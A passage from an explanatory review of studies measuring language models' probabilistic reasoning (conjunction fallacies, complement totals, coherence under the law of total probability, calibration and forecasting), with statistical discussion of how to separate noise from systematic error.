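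The fall from 98.5% to 42.6% between Linda and Mary suggests that GPT-3.5 mostly relied on the first of these, memory. An even larger gap appeared in October 2026 with Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, asked it a classic conjunction problem 500 times and an edited version with the same structure another 500 times. Jev was right every time on the original and wrong every time on the edited version, where it gave the wrong option a probability of 97% to 98%. (This is the probability that the option is the correct choice, not the probability that a person has a certain job.)

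They then wrote 30 more scenarios and ran each 500 times, half with the answers in reverse order. Jev chose the conjunction in 54% of the 15,000 responses. It was wrong every time in nine scenarios and right every time in eleven, so it wasn't just guessing. In two others, its accuracy went from 0% to 100% depending on the order of the answers. The problem was visible only when comparing scenarios, because the model would have looked stable if any one question had been repeated.

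Pooling the runs makes the result look more precise than it is, as with Zhou and colleagues' programming problems. Treating all 15,000 responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, but the standard error for new scenarios of the same kind could be as high as 9 points.

Jev writes no reasoning before it answers, so its failures may not carry over to models that do. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) finds that models are generally more robust on counterintuitive probability problems with reasoning switched on. It also suggests that some of their correct answers depend on recognizing familiar wording. Even strong models did noticeably worse when the prompt contained a flawed argument for a wrong answer, although a firm grasp of the relevant rule should protect against this. The drop was largest when the argument came from another model's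 mistake.

Chadimová and colleagues removed familiar cues in another way, by replacing words such as "artist" and "reading" in the café problem with meaningless codes. The question became whether X is "b321" or "b321 who likes to 4l5i". Across four models, correct answers rose from 0 of 80 to 13 of 40. But GPT-4 was right in all 10 runs when the prompt said what kind of thing each code stood for, and in only 1 of 10 when it didn't. Gemini was right in none of the runs with that information and in all 10 without it. Gemini explained one wrong choice by saying that the extra code added a specific detail and so made the option more likely. This explanation looks more like a general preference for detail, and has nothing to do with stereotypes about artists.

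### Separate estimates

In all these tests, the model chooses between two statements shown together, so a model that has learned the conjunction rule can answer without estimating either probability. Researchers can instead ask for the two probabilities in separate runs. The rule is then no direct help, because the model sees only one of the statements in each run. This tests whether its estimate falls far enough when the event has to meet an extra condition.

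A model can therefore pass one kind of test and fail the other, for example by picking "bank teller" whenever it sees both options but giving 0.05 for "bank teller" in one run and 0.08 for "feminist bank teller" in the next. Separate estimates also leave less room for dispute over what "probable" means, because a request for a number between 0 and 100 is hard to read as a question about plausibility.

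Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, used separate estimates in a benchmark that mainly measures whether models are too optimistic. It includes 50 conjunction items and 96 items on a second rule, that a probability should rise as the evidence for an event gets stronger and fall as it gets weaker. The second set consists of ladders with four steps. For example, a student might have solved none, a few, most or all of the practice problems before an exam, and the estimated chance of passing should go up at each step. If it goes down, that is a reversal. The results in English were:

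| Model | Conjunction violations | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |

Three of the models also answered in nine other languages. Conjunction violations remained rare; the highest rate was 15%, for Haiku in Chinese. Reversals ranged from 26% to 47%, and Gemini had the highest rate, in Japanese.

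The low rates in the first column are encouraging, and memory of the Linda problem can hardly explain them, since the model doesn't see the two statements together. But they are based on few comparisons. The 50 items form 10 sets, and every reported rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 comparisons per model and language. A model with a true violation rate of 14% would have a 5% chance of showing no violations in 20 comparisons.

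The reversals are more surprising, because random answers without ties would produce a rate of only 50%. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training corrects a one-step rule more easily than it teaches a model to update consistently over four steps. A simpler possibility is that neighboring steps on a ladder differ so little that noise often puts them in the wrong order.

### How many violations noise produces

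Take a model whose separate estimates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04, about the same as AuditForecast's. If its average estimates are 0.30 for A and 0.27 for "A and B", it is coherent on average. The difference between two single answers, however, has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √2 = 0.057, almost twice the gap of 0.03. If the noise is normally distributed, "A and B" gets the higher number 30% of the time:

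| Average for A minus average for "A and B" | Violations, single answers | Violations, averages of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4% | Almost 0% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 0.3% |
| 0.03 | 30% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 43% | 29% |
| −0.03 (wrong order) | 70% | 95% |

The same figures apply to neighboring steps on an evidence ladder. With single answers and steps of 0.03, noise alone would produce about as many reversals as OptimismBench found in English. With averages of ten runs, noise would produce only 5%, so a rate near 30% would suggest a systematic cause unless the steps were much smaller. Design may also explain part of the difference between the two batteries, since an added condition can cut a probability in half, while one more piece of evidence may move it by only a few points.

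A violation rate is hard to interpret by itself. In 50 pairs with a true gap of 0.03, a coherent but noisy model would break the conjunction rule about 15 times if it answered each question once. Only a count well above 15 in that test is evidence of a fallacy.

To show a systematic fallacy with separate estimates, a study must run each question enough times and report the average and spread of the answers, not just which estimate was higher. If the average for the conjunction is 0.03 higher than the average for one of its parts, the difference is 1.7 standard errors with ten runs of each question, which could easily be chance, and 2.9 with thirty. Testing 50 pairs at the usual 5% threshold can produce two or three false alarms, so the study must also correct for the number of tests, as Jiang and colleagues did.

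Ties should be counted separately. A model that answers 0.05 to every question never violates the conjunction rule, because giving "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" the same probability is not a violation. Models often repeat the same few numbers, so some low violation rates may come from rounding.

If the average of repeated estimates is higher for "A and B" than for "A", the error is systematic, but it need not come from stereotypes or ignorance of the conjunction rule. In the Bayesian Sampler, for instance, drawing fewer samples for "A and B" than for "A" is enough to produce this error.

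For choices between two options, the equivalent evidence of systematic error is an error rate clearly above 50% over many runs that include both orders of the answers, with the rate reported separately for each scenario. By this standard, Jev's errors are systematic in at least the nine scenarios where it was always wrong, although its overall error rate of 54% doesn't show this.

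## Experiments on other rules of probability

The conjunction rule only requires that "A and B" be no more probable than A. Other rules require an exact total. For instance, the probability that a student passes an exam and the probability that the student doesn't must add up to 1. With such rules, researchers can measure the size and direction of each error instead of only counting violations.

### Totals for opposite outcomes

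Two outcomes are complements if exactly one of them must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 1. In an early test, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, 2024) gave Google's PaLM 2 questions from a prediction market for Google employees. They asked about each event and, separately, about its opposite. The average answers were 0.25 and 0.60, a total of about 0.86.

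These low answers made PaLM 2 look like a better forecaster than it was. Most of the events didn't happen, so its direct answers had a good Brier score of 0.122. When Pratt and colleagues instead calculated each forecast by subtracting its answer about the opposite event from 1, the score was a worse 0.181.

OptimismBench is a much larger test of complements. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, small businesses, health habits and similar matters. They asked 16 models from eight developers for the probability of a good outcome and, in a separate run, of the matching bad one. Each question had five to ten runs, at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.0. The score for a pair is:

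score = P(good) − [100 − P(bad)]

In one scenario, a student has attended most classes but feels unsure about some topics. GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The second estimate implies an 80% chance of passing, so the score is 72 − 80 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama call positive average scores optimistic and negative ones pessimistic.

By this measure, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with averages from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic. The 95% confidence intervals extend about two to three points in each direction, and none includes zero.

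Noise between runs can't explain these averages, because errors in both directions would cancel out. The pull toward 0.5 in the two noise-based models of human judgment can't explain them either, because it raises a low probability by as much as it lowers the probability of its complement, so the total stays at 100%. Some other effect must raise the answers for both outcomes in most of the language models and lower them in two.

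The score probably doesn't measure optimism. It equals P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so it only shows how far the two probabilities' total is from 100. A model that gives every student a 95% chance of passing and a 5% chance of not passing scores zero, however weak the students are. GPT-5.4's example counts as pessimistic even though the model rated the student likely to pass.

GPT-5.4-mini's answers averaged about 57 for good outcomes and 56 for bad ones. Its score of +13.1 therefore comes from high answers to both questions, which Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge is not optimism in the usual sense. Sonnet's answers averaged about 43 for good outcomes and 49 for bad ones. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Sonnet underestimates good outcomes, but this assumes that the right average is 50, and invented scenarios have no right answer to check against.

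The wording may also affect the results. In the published examples, the good outcome is an affirmative statement and the bad one contains "not", so a general tendency to agree with affirmative statements would look like optimism. Also asking about "fails" and "does not fail" would help distinguish the two.

The models made no such errors on 15 control questions that stated the probability, for example that a program accepts 25% of applicants, and every model's average score was zero. So the models can subtract from 100, and the errors appear when they have to form a new estimate in each run.

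### How training and choice of model affect the totals

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the chat versions that developers made from them. The chat version scored lower than the base model in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and higher in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points.

A lower score was not always an improvement. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, but Qwen3-4B went from +0.4 to −15.5. The comparison is good evidence that this training changes the totals, since the two versions of a model otherwise have the same design and initial training. It is weaker evidence about Qwen and Llama in general. Models from one family share training methods, so the five Qwen pairs are not independent tests. Also, only about 60% of the replies from the two larger Llama base models contained a usable number.

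Differences between models' average scores, a form of level noise, account for 35.3% of the variance between pairs of questions. Differences between scenarios account for 24.2%, and differences between subject areas for 3.7%. A second calculation in the paper's appendix, with slightly more pairs, gives 38.6% for models and 20.0% for scenarios.

The scenario share means that some pairs have high totals in most models, perhaps because their two questions are not exact opposites in practice. The remaining 36.8% is stable pattern noise plus any run noise left after averaging five to ten runs. A user who knows a model's average score can therefore correct only part of the error on any one question.

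In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores varied more between models (a standard deviation of 7.2 points) than between languages (1.5 points).

### A noise floor for single answers

Average scores can hide errors that cancel out. If two pairs of answers should each total 1, but one adds up to 0.8 and the other to 1.2, the average total is 1 even though both pairs are wrong. Researchers usually avoid this by averaging the absolute sizes of the violations. Noise increases this average, as it does a count of conjunction violations, so researchers need to know how large a violation noise alone would produce.

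Li and colleagues measured this in their September 2026 audit of the commercial model Jev, using 160 short texts with three possible labels each. For example, a statement may follow from a text, contradict it, or do neither. They asked Jev in separate calls whether each label was correct and whether it was not correct, which gave 480 pairs of questions. For comparison, they asked Qwen3.8-27B the same questions with its reasoning switched off.

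| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | Qwen3.8-27B, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of violation | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.293 |
| Average total | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 66.5% |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 | 31 | 47 | 4 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 196 |

Qwen's stated probabilities for an event and its complement tend to add up to more than 1, while its token probabilities add up to far less than 1, so at least part of the violation comes from the method of reading out the probability. When stating probabilities, Qwen also favors certain numbers, mostly 0.05 and 0.95. Two such answers either add up to exactly 1 or miss it by 0.90, which is why Qwen's stated violations are rarer than Jev's but larger on average.

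To find the noise floor, Li and colleagues put every question to Jev a second time a few minutes later. Suppose the two answers for a pair add up to 1.07 the first time and 1.04 the second time (invented figures). The difference of 0.03 can only come from noise. But it contains the noise of two totals, and a violation contains the noise of only one. If the noise is normally distributed, the difference between two totals is typically √2 times as large as the noise in a single total, so the researchers divide by √2:

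noise floor = average of |first total − second total| / √2

For the invented pair this gives 0.021. Jev's average over all pairs was 0.013, and its violation of 0.064 is about five times as large.

Averaging the two rounds of answers also indicates that the violations are not pure noise. If they were, averaging would reduce them from 0.064 to about 0.045, but it reduced them only to 0.063.

### Three outcomes instead of two

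Exactly one of the three labels applies to each text, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's total for the three labels averaged 1.14 and was above 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Li and colleagues found the source of the excess by comparing averages. Coherent answers about single labels must average 1/3, whichever labels are correct, and answers about "not X" and "Y or Z", which describe the same event, must each average 2/3.

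| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, stated | Qwen, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | +0.047 | +0.009 | −0.095 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | +0.007 | +0.046 | −0.169 |
| Is the label Y or Z? | 0.667 | −0.043 | not asked | −0.232 |

(The last three columns give the difference from the coherent average.)

Jev's and Qwen's stated probabilities for complementary statements had the same average sum, but Jev's were too high for single labels, while Qwen's were too high for statements with "not".

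Two of Jev's three figures match the noise-based models well. A pull toward 0.5 that raises an average of 1/3 by 0.047 should lower an average of 2/3 by the same amount, and Jev's answers for "Y or Z" were 0.043 too low. But its answers for "not X", which describes the same event, were slightly too high. A pull that depends only on the probability would affect both descriptions equally, so it explains at most part of Jev's behavior.

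Jev's violations were largest when its confidence was low. For complements, they averaged 0.142 when its probability for the label was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026), which tests whether probabilities still agree after some answer options are merged, reports a similar pattern for models that answer questions about images. In the smallest model, violations averaged 0.16 when the most probable option had a probability below 0.5, and 0.09 when it had at least 0.9. Qwen's token probabilities did not become more coherent as confidence increased.

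Some models satisfy the complement rule, the simplest test of coherence, much better but can still violate other rules. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 a task on which people had committed several kinds of fallacy. Its probabilities for an event and its complement added up to almost exactly 1, but it committed some fallacies when judging events joined by "and" or "or".

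### Is it the logic or the wording?

Li and colleagues' noise floor includes only the variation between identical requests. Asking about a complement also changes the wording, which can affect the answer by itself. Jev's answers for "not X" and "Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its violation of the complement rule.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) includes a control for this. Imel and Qi studied simulations in which artificial agents exchange probability estimates for a claim. Each prompt gives the agent's current probability and those of its neighbors. To create the complement of a claim such as "the token is red", where the token can only be red or blue, they changed the claim to "the token is blue" and every probability p in the prompt to 1 − p. Neither claim contains "not". They also wrote a paraphrase of each claim.

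The experiments used three small open models, each with three or four billion parameters. Asking about a claim's complement produced inconsistencies two to ten times as large as the change from paraphrasing the claim, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the violations, at least in these models. The errors were concentrated in a minority of cases. When Qwen3-4B was given evidence about which claim was true, the two probabilities added up to exactly 1 in 215 of 288 pairs.

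Imel and Qi then collected 80 answers to each question in a smaller set. This allowed them to compare two quantities:

violation of the averages = |average answer for A + average answer for not-A − 1|

average violation = average of |one answer for A + one answer for not-A − 1|

The average violation across individual pairs of answers can't be smaller than the violation of the average answers. Suppose a model is asked for the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't, and answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random to each question. Both averages are 0.5, so they add up to 1 and the violation is 0. But half of the individual pairs add up to 0.4 or 1.6, so the average violation is 0.3.

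For Llama-3.2-3B with evidence, the average violation was 0.184 when computed from single answers and 0.168 when computed from the averages of 80 answers, so averaging reduced the violation by less than a tenth. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer all 80 times, so averaging could not reduce its violation. This part of the study used only six pairs of claims, and its temperature of 0.2 keeps noise low. At a higher temperature, noise would probably account for more of the violation.

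### Why the questions need separate conversations

Models look far more coherent when they can see their earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested three models on forecasting questions and three rules: the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1, a broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one, and two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions were asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 in 30 for Gemma 4.

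The first figure makes no allowance for noise. Answers of 0.62 and 0.65 to the same question break the third rule, though few people would call this a failure of reasoning. The second figure can make a model look more consistent than it is, because a model that has just written "0.6" for one outcome can get "0.4" for the other by subtraction. A test of whether a model's estimates fit together therefore needs separate conversations and a correction for noise.

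### The law of total probability

The most careful test of this kind is *Latent Coherence*, which Peter Potash published in October 2026. It concerns the law of total probability. To find how probable an event is, one can go through the possible situations, multiply the probability of each by the event's probability in that situation, and add up the results:

P(X) = P(z₁) × P(X | z₁) + P(z₂) × P(X | z₂) + …

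One of Potash's questions is whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Three sources have reported on it, and the prompt lists how often their earlier reports were correct. A source is either careful, with 85% of its reports correct, or careless, with 55% correct. The prompt doesn't say which kind each source is, so the model has to infer it. The correct probability that one of them, a newspaper, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The total is:

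0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A model can be coherent even if all of these numbers are wrong, but its direct answer about the plant has to match the total implied by its other answers. Potash asked for all five probabilities in separate calls. The residual is the direct answer minus the calculated total, with both in log-odds. If a model answered 0.35 directly and its other answers implied 0.307, the residual would be −0.62 − (−0.81), or about 0.19. For probabilities near 0.5, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

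Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The items concerned news sources, machine faults or claims with several parts. Many came in two versions, one with exact figures and one with only verbal descriptions, such as "usually". The simpler items with exact figures required only calculation, and their residuals were close to zero. Residuals were much larger for multi-part claims with verbal descriptions, at 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

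The models had little trouble with the simple totals, as each one's probabilities for the possible situations typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. In OptimismBench, by contrast, most totals clearly differed from 1. One likely reason is that Potash's prompts give the evidence needed to work out an answer, while the model has to guess in OptimismBench's scenarios.

### Subtracting the noise

To separate noise from persistent incoherence, Potash asked 60 of the items in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The analysis treats each residual as the sum of a lasting part and noise:

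rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ

Here i is the item and k the wording. The lasting part, μᵢ, is the same in all three wordings, and the noise eᵢₖ changes from one to the next. Two invented items illustrate the difference:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0900 |
| Item B | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0025 |

Both items have an average residual of 0.20, but the average for item A could easily be chance. As in the correction of squared bias for a small number of runs, Potash subtracts the noise that remains in the average, here a third of the noise variance:

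noise² = average over items of the variance across wordings

persistent residual² = average over items of (average residual)² − noise²/3

For a set of items like A, this gives 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01, and the square root is a persistent residual of 0.10. For a set like B, it gives 0.04 − 0.0008 = 0.0392, and the persistent residual is almost 0.20. If the difference is negative, the persistent residual counts as zero.

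These are the results for the seven models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 [0.06, 0.11] | 0.08 [0.02, 0.13] | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 [0.07, 0.17] | 0.00 [0.00, 0.14] | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 [0.10, 0.21] | 0.27 [0.10, 0.40] | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 [0.15, 0.27] | 0.21 [0.00, 0.32] | 0.51 |
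| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 [0.19, 0.34] | 0.28 [0.10, 0.40] | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 [0.20, 0.33] | 0.11 [0.00, 0.25] | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 [0.27, 0.49] | 0.35 [0.15, 0.48] | 0.64 |

The first column can't be compared directly with the other two. It averages the absolute residuals over 90 items in one wording. The other two come from the reworded items, which were harder overall, and they give more weight to large residuals. DeepSeek, for example, was almost exactly coherent on most items but far off on a few.

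GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and nearly the same noise, but GLM's persistent residual is 0.11 and Gemini's is 0.28. The difference would matter to someone who averages many answers. A single residual is typically about 0.54 for GLM and 0.57 for Gemini. If the noise is independent, averaging ten answers would reduce these to about 0.20 and 0.32, and more averaging would not bring Gemini's below 0.28. But the two confidence intervals overlap between 0.10 and 0.25, so the data don't firmly establish that Gemini is worse. Even for Gemini, noise made up about three quarters of the mean square residual.

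GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with direct answers that differed from the calculated totals by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Potash detected persistent incoherence in GPT but not in Opus. It could have missed a persistent residual in Opus as large as GPT's, because Opus's noise was twice as large and its interval extends to 0.14.

The direction of the persistent errors mostly varied from item to item, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct them. Some models did tend to err in one direction on multi-part claims, which are true only if all their parts are true. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its calculated totals, as expected from a model that overestimates conjunctions, while Gemini's were lower.

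### Residuals, accuracy and reasoning

Potash, who knew the correct probability for every item, found that incoherent answers were also less accurate in all seven models. The rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. When the residual was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the residual was at most 0.1.

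Part of this link is automatic, because if the direct answer and the calculated total differ by 0.6, at least one must be wrong by 0.3 or more. The link is still useful because a user can compute the residual without knowing the truth, but the residual doesn't indicate which number to trust. The calculated total was closer to the truth on 64% of Gemini's incoherent items but only 28% of Haiku's. GPT had just two such items, so its figure for large residuals is weak evidence.

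The analysis also used only one wording, so it doesn't separate persistent errors from noise. An unlucky draw in the direct answer increases both the residual and the error, so some of the warnings may disappear when the user asks again.

Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent. GPT and Opus wrote the least, with about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens per answer. DeepSeek wrote about 16,900 and ranked third in coherence. Grok, GLM and Gemini wrote between 4,400 and 7,200 and were less coherent than DeepSeek. These models differ in many other ways, and hard questions may cause both long reasoning and large residuals.

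Potash therefore also compared the three wordings of the same item within each model. If longer reasoning helped, the wording that led to more of it should have had a smaller residual. The correlations between reasoning length and residual size ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, and every confidence interval included zero. This comparison covers only natural variation in length, so it doesn't show what would happen with reasoning switched off.

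### What the noise estimate mixes together

Each wording went to each model only once, so what Potash calls rewording noise also contains run noise and may consist mostly of it.

This doesn't invalidate the persistent residual, because the correction subtracts both kinds of noise together. But it affects Potash's suggestion that averaging several samples would reduce GLM's incoherence. Repeating one prompt would be enough if the noise comes from the runs, but if it comes from the wording, the user would also have to vary the prompt.

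The three wordings are also similar. All the conditional questions began with the same sentence, an instruction to suppose that the model had learned a fact from a completely reliable check. If a model misunderstands that sentence, the error appears in every wording and counts as persistent incoherence.

A smaller complication is that the log-odds scale can produce a persistent residual even when a model's average probabilities are coherent. Suppose a model's direct answer is 0.05 half the time and 0.15 half the time, while its calculated total is always 0.10. Its average answer equals the total, but the log-odds residuals are −0.75 and +0.46, which average −0.14. With noise of about 0.5, this effect could create a residual of up to roughly 0.1, which is about the size of GLM's but well below Gemini's.

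The small number of items is the most serious limit. The noise and persistent residuals come from 83 comparisons on 57 items. The multi-part claims provided two comparisons each, and both used the same direct answer, so they are not independent. Potash's confidence intervals assume independence, so they are probably somewhat too narrow. Results for subgroups, such as Gemini's larger persistent residual on items with verbal descriptions, are even less certain.

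Halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many items, or 228. Running each wording five times would separate variation between runs from the effect of wording, and would take at least 75 calls per item. Together, these changes would require about 17,000 calls per model, eleven times as many as in the original study. At the prices Potash paid, this would cost roughly $45 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $750 for Grok 4.7.

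## Tests against known probabilities and real outcomes

Tests of coherence compare a model's answers only with one another. To find bias, researchers need to compare those answers with something outside the model, such as the exact probabilities in games of chance or the outcomes of real events.

### Marbles, dice and doors

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) tested twelve models on unfinished sentences about random draws. In one, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to fill in the color drawn. The researchers compared the token probabilities of the two colors with the correct ones. "Red" should have had 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

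Other problems asked which kind of tree lightning had struck in a grove, or which whole number someone had drawn at random from a short range. The score for each problem is the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. When there are only two colors, this distance is √2 times the error in either color's probability. GPT-4o's average score of 0.40 on the marble problems therefore means its probability for each color was off by 0.28 on average. The best of the twelve models, GPT-3.5, was off by 0.21. Random probabilities would have been off by 0.19, and always giving the more numerous color 70% would have been off by 0.11.

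A model that guesses the draw should favor the more numerous color, as in the example of the biased coin, so a strong preference for red isn't necessarily a mistake. But the prompts told the assistant models to match the numbers in the text, and some errors didn't depend on those numbers. When a sentence listed purple before white, GPT-4o-mini gave purple nearly all the probability in each of 100 problems, even though white was more numerous in half of them. When white came first, it chose the more numerous color in 99 of 100.

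Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), by the same team, repeated the marble test on newer models, with 10,000 new problems for each. GPT-5.2 always favored the more numerous color, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favored the color listed first. GPT-4o still had the lowest average error. OpenAI provides token probabilities for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only with reasoning switched off, so the results don't show how these models would answer after working out the odds.

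Stated probabilities are much more accurate when the answer can be calculated. All seven models in *Latent Coherence* solved the simpler items with exact figures almost perfectly.

*Intern-Decision* (2026) describes how to build a broader test from 24 kinds of random process. A program computes every correct probability as an exact fraction. For a fair die, a model has to give 1/6 to each face and zero to faces that don't exist. Another question is a version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and a host who knows where the prize is opens a different door without the prize. The contestant's door keeps its probability of 1/3, so the other closed door has 2/3. Each question comes with its answers in both orders, which would expose a preference like GPT-4o-mini's.

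### Reliability curves and expected calibration error

For real events, researchers can plot calibration as a reliability curve, which shows the share of events that happened in each bin of forecasts against the bin's average forecast. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter than the diagonal, because events with low forecasts happen more often than predicted and events with high forecasts happen less often.

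Here is an overconfident forecaster with 100 forecasts in three bins (invented figures):

| Forecasts in bin | Average forecast | Share that happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The weighted average of the gaps is the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.07

Expected calibration error has a noise floor, like the measures of incoherence. In a bin with 29 forecasts near 0.5, the share of events that happen typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.07 through chance alone. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who spread 287 forecasts evenly over ten bins would have an expected calibration error of about 0.06, or about 0.03 with 965 forecasts.

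### How well calibrated current models are

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) reports a test of 287 forecasts. Eight recent models answered questions about events whose outcomes were still unknown on July 1, 2026, such as whether British economic growth would speed up. The models could search for news and web pages, but only those published before that date.

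GPT-6 Astra had an expected calibration error of 0.058, which a perfectly calibrated model could have by chance in a test of this size. Claude Opus 5.5's error of 0.110 is hard to explain by chance, although its Brier score was nearly as good (0.181, against 0.173 for GPT-6 Astra). Either model could be used to judge which events are more likely, but GPT-6 Astra's probabilities are better for decisions that weigh a probability against costs, such as whether to buy insurance.

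Searching improved calibration for seven of the eight models, but it could not fix errors in the evidence itself. On 76 of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5, both with and without search. In one case, all the published box-office forecasts for a film were too high, and the models repeated the mistake. Running the models again or averaging their forecasts would hardly help with such a question.

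Calibration also depends on the kind of question, so a good result on one set of questions is weak evidence about another. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models' predictions of scientific advances. On multiple-choice questions about how something would work, GPT-5.4 had an expected calibration error of 0.033 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.022, while all the other models had at least 0.2. On questions about whether an advance was feasible, every model was overconfident, with errors between 0.16 and 0.31.

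Models can be especially overconfident about their own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open math problems in geometric analysis and stated its chance of solving each one. Its forecasts for 87 problems averaged 0.617, but it solved only nine (10.3%). That gap of 0.514 means its Brier score was at least 0.264, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 0.5 every time.

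Its forecasts were still useful for ranking problems. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. A mathematician could have used the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate how many the model would solve.

### Similar scores, different errors

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues used the BIN model, which separates bias, information and noise, to look for such differences. They trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events. They tested each version on 965 other questions, sampling five answers per question at temperature 1. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026. The prompts included summaries of news articles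 from before the forecast date.

During training, the model answered each question eight times. Answers that scored above the average of the eight became more likely, and the others became less likely. The five versions differed only in their scoring rule. All five rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster who thinks an event has probability q gets the best expected score by reporting q. For the Brier score, this holds because any other report worsens the expected score by the squared difference between the report and q.

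Proper scoring rules can penalize the same error very differently. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.01 instead of 0.10 raises the Brier penalty only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. The Beta(8,8) rule is sensitive mainly to changes near 0.5, while Beta(2,8) gives more weight to low probabilities. The spherical rule, like the Brier score, varies smoothly over the whole scale.

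The table's last three columns show how much each component contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of the Brier score that the BIN model estimates for the untrained model. A negative number means the component got worse.

| Reward | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
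| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |
| Untrained | 0.186 | 0.110 | | | |

The logarithmic and Brier versions have almost the same Brier score, and each improved by about 9.9% under the BIN model. But noise reduction accounts for about a quarter of the logarithmic version's improvement and very little of the Brier version's. The Brier version gained more from information.

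Turtel and colleagues repeated the training of these two versions three times. The small differences in Brier score varied from run to run, and the logarithmic version's calibration error ranged from 0.031 to 0.063, but the difference in information and noise persisted. On average, the two versions ranked events by probability equally well, presumably because the Brier version's extra information and noise offset each other.

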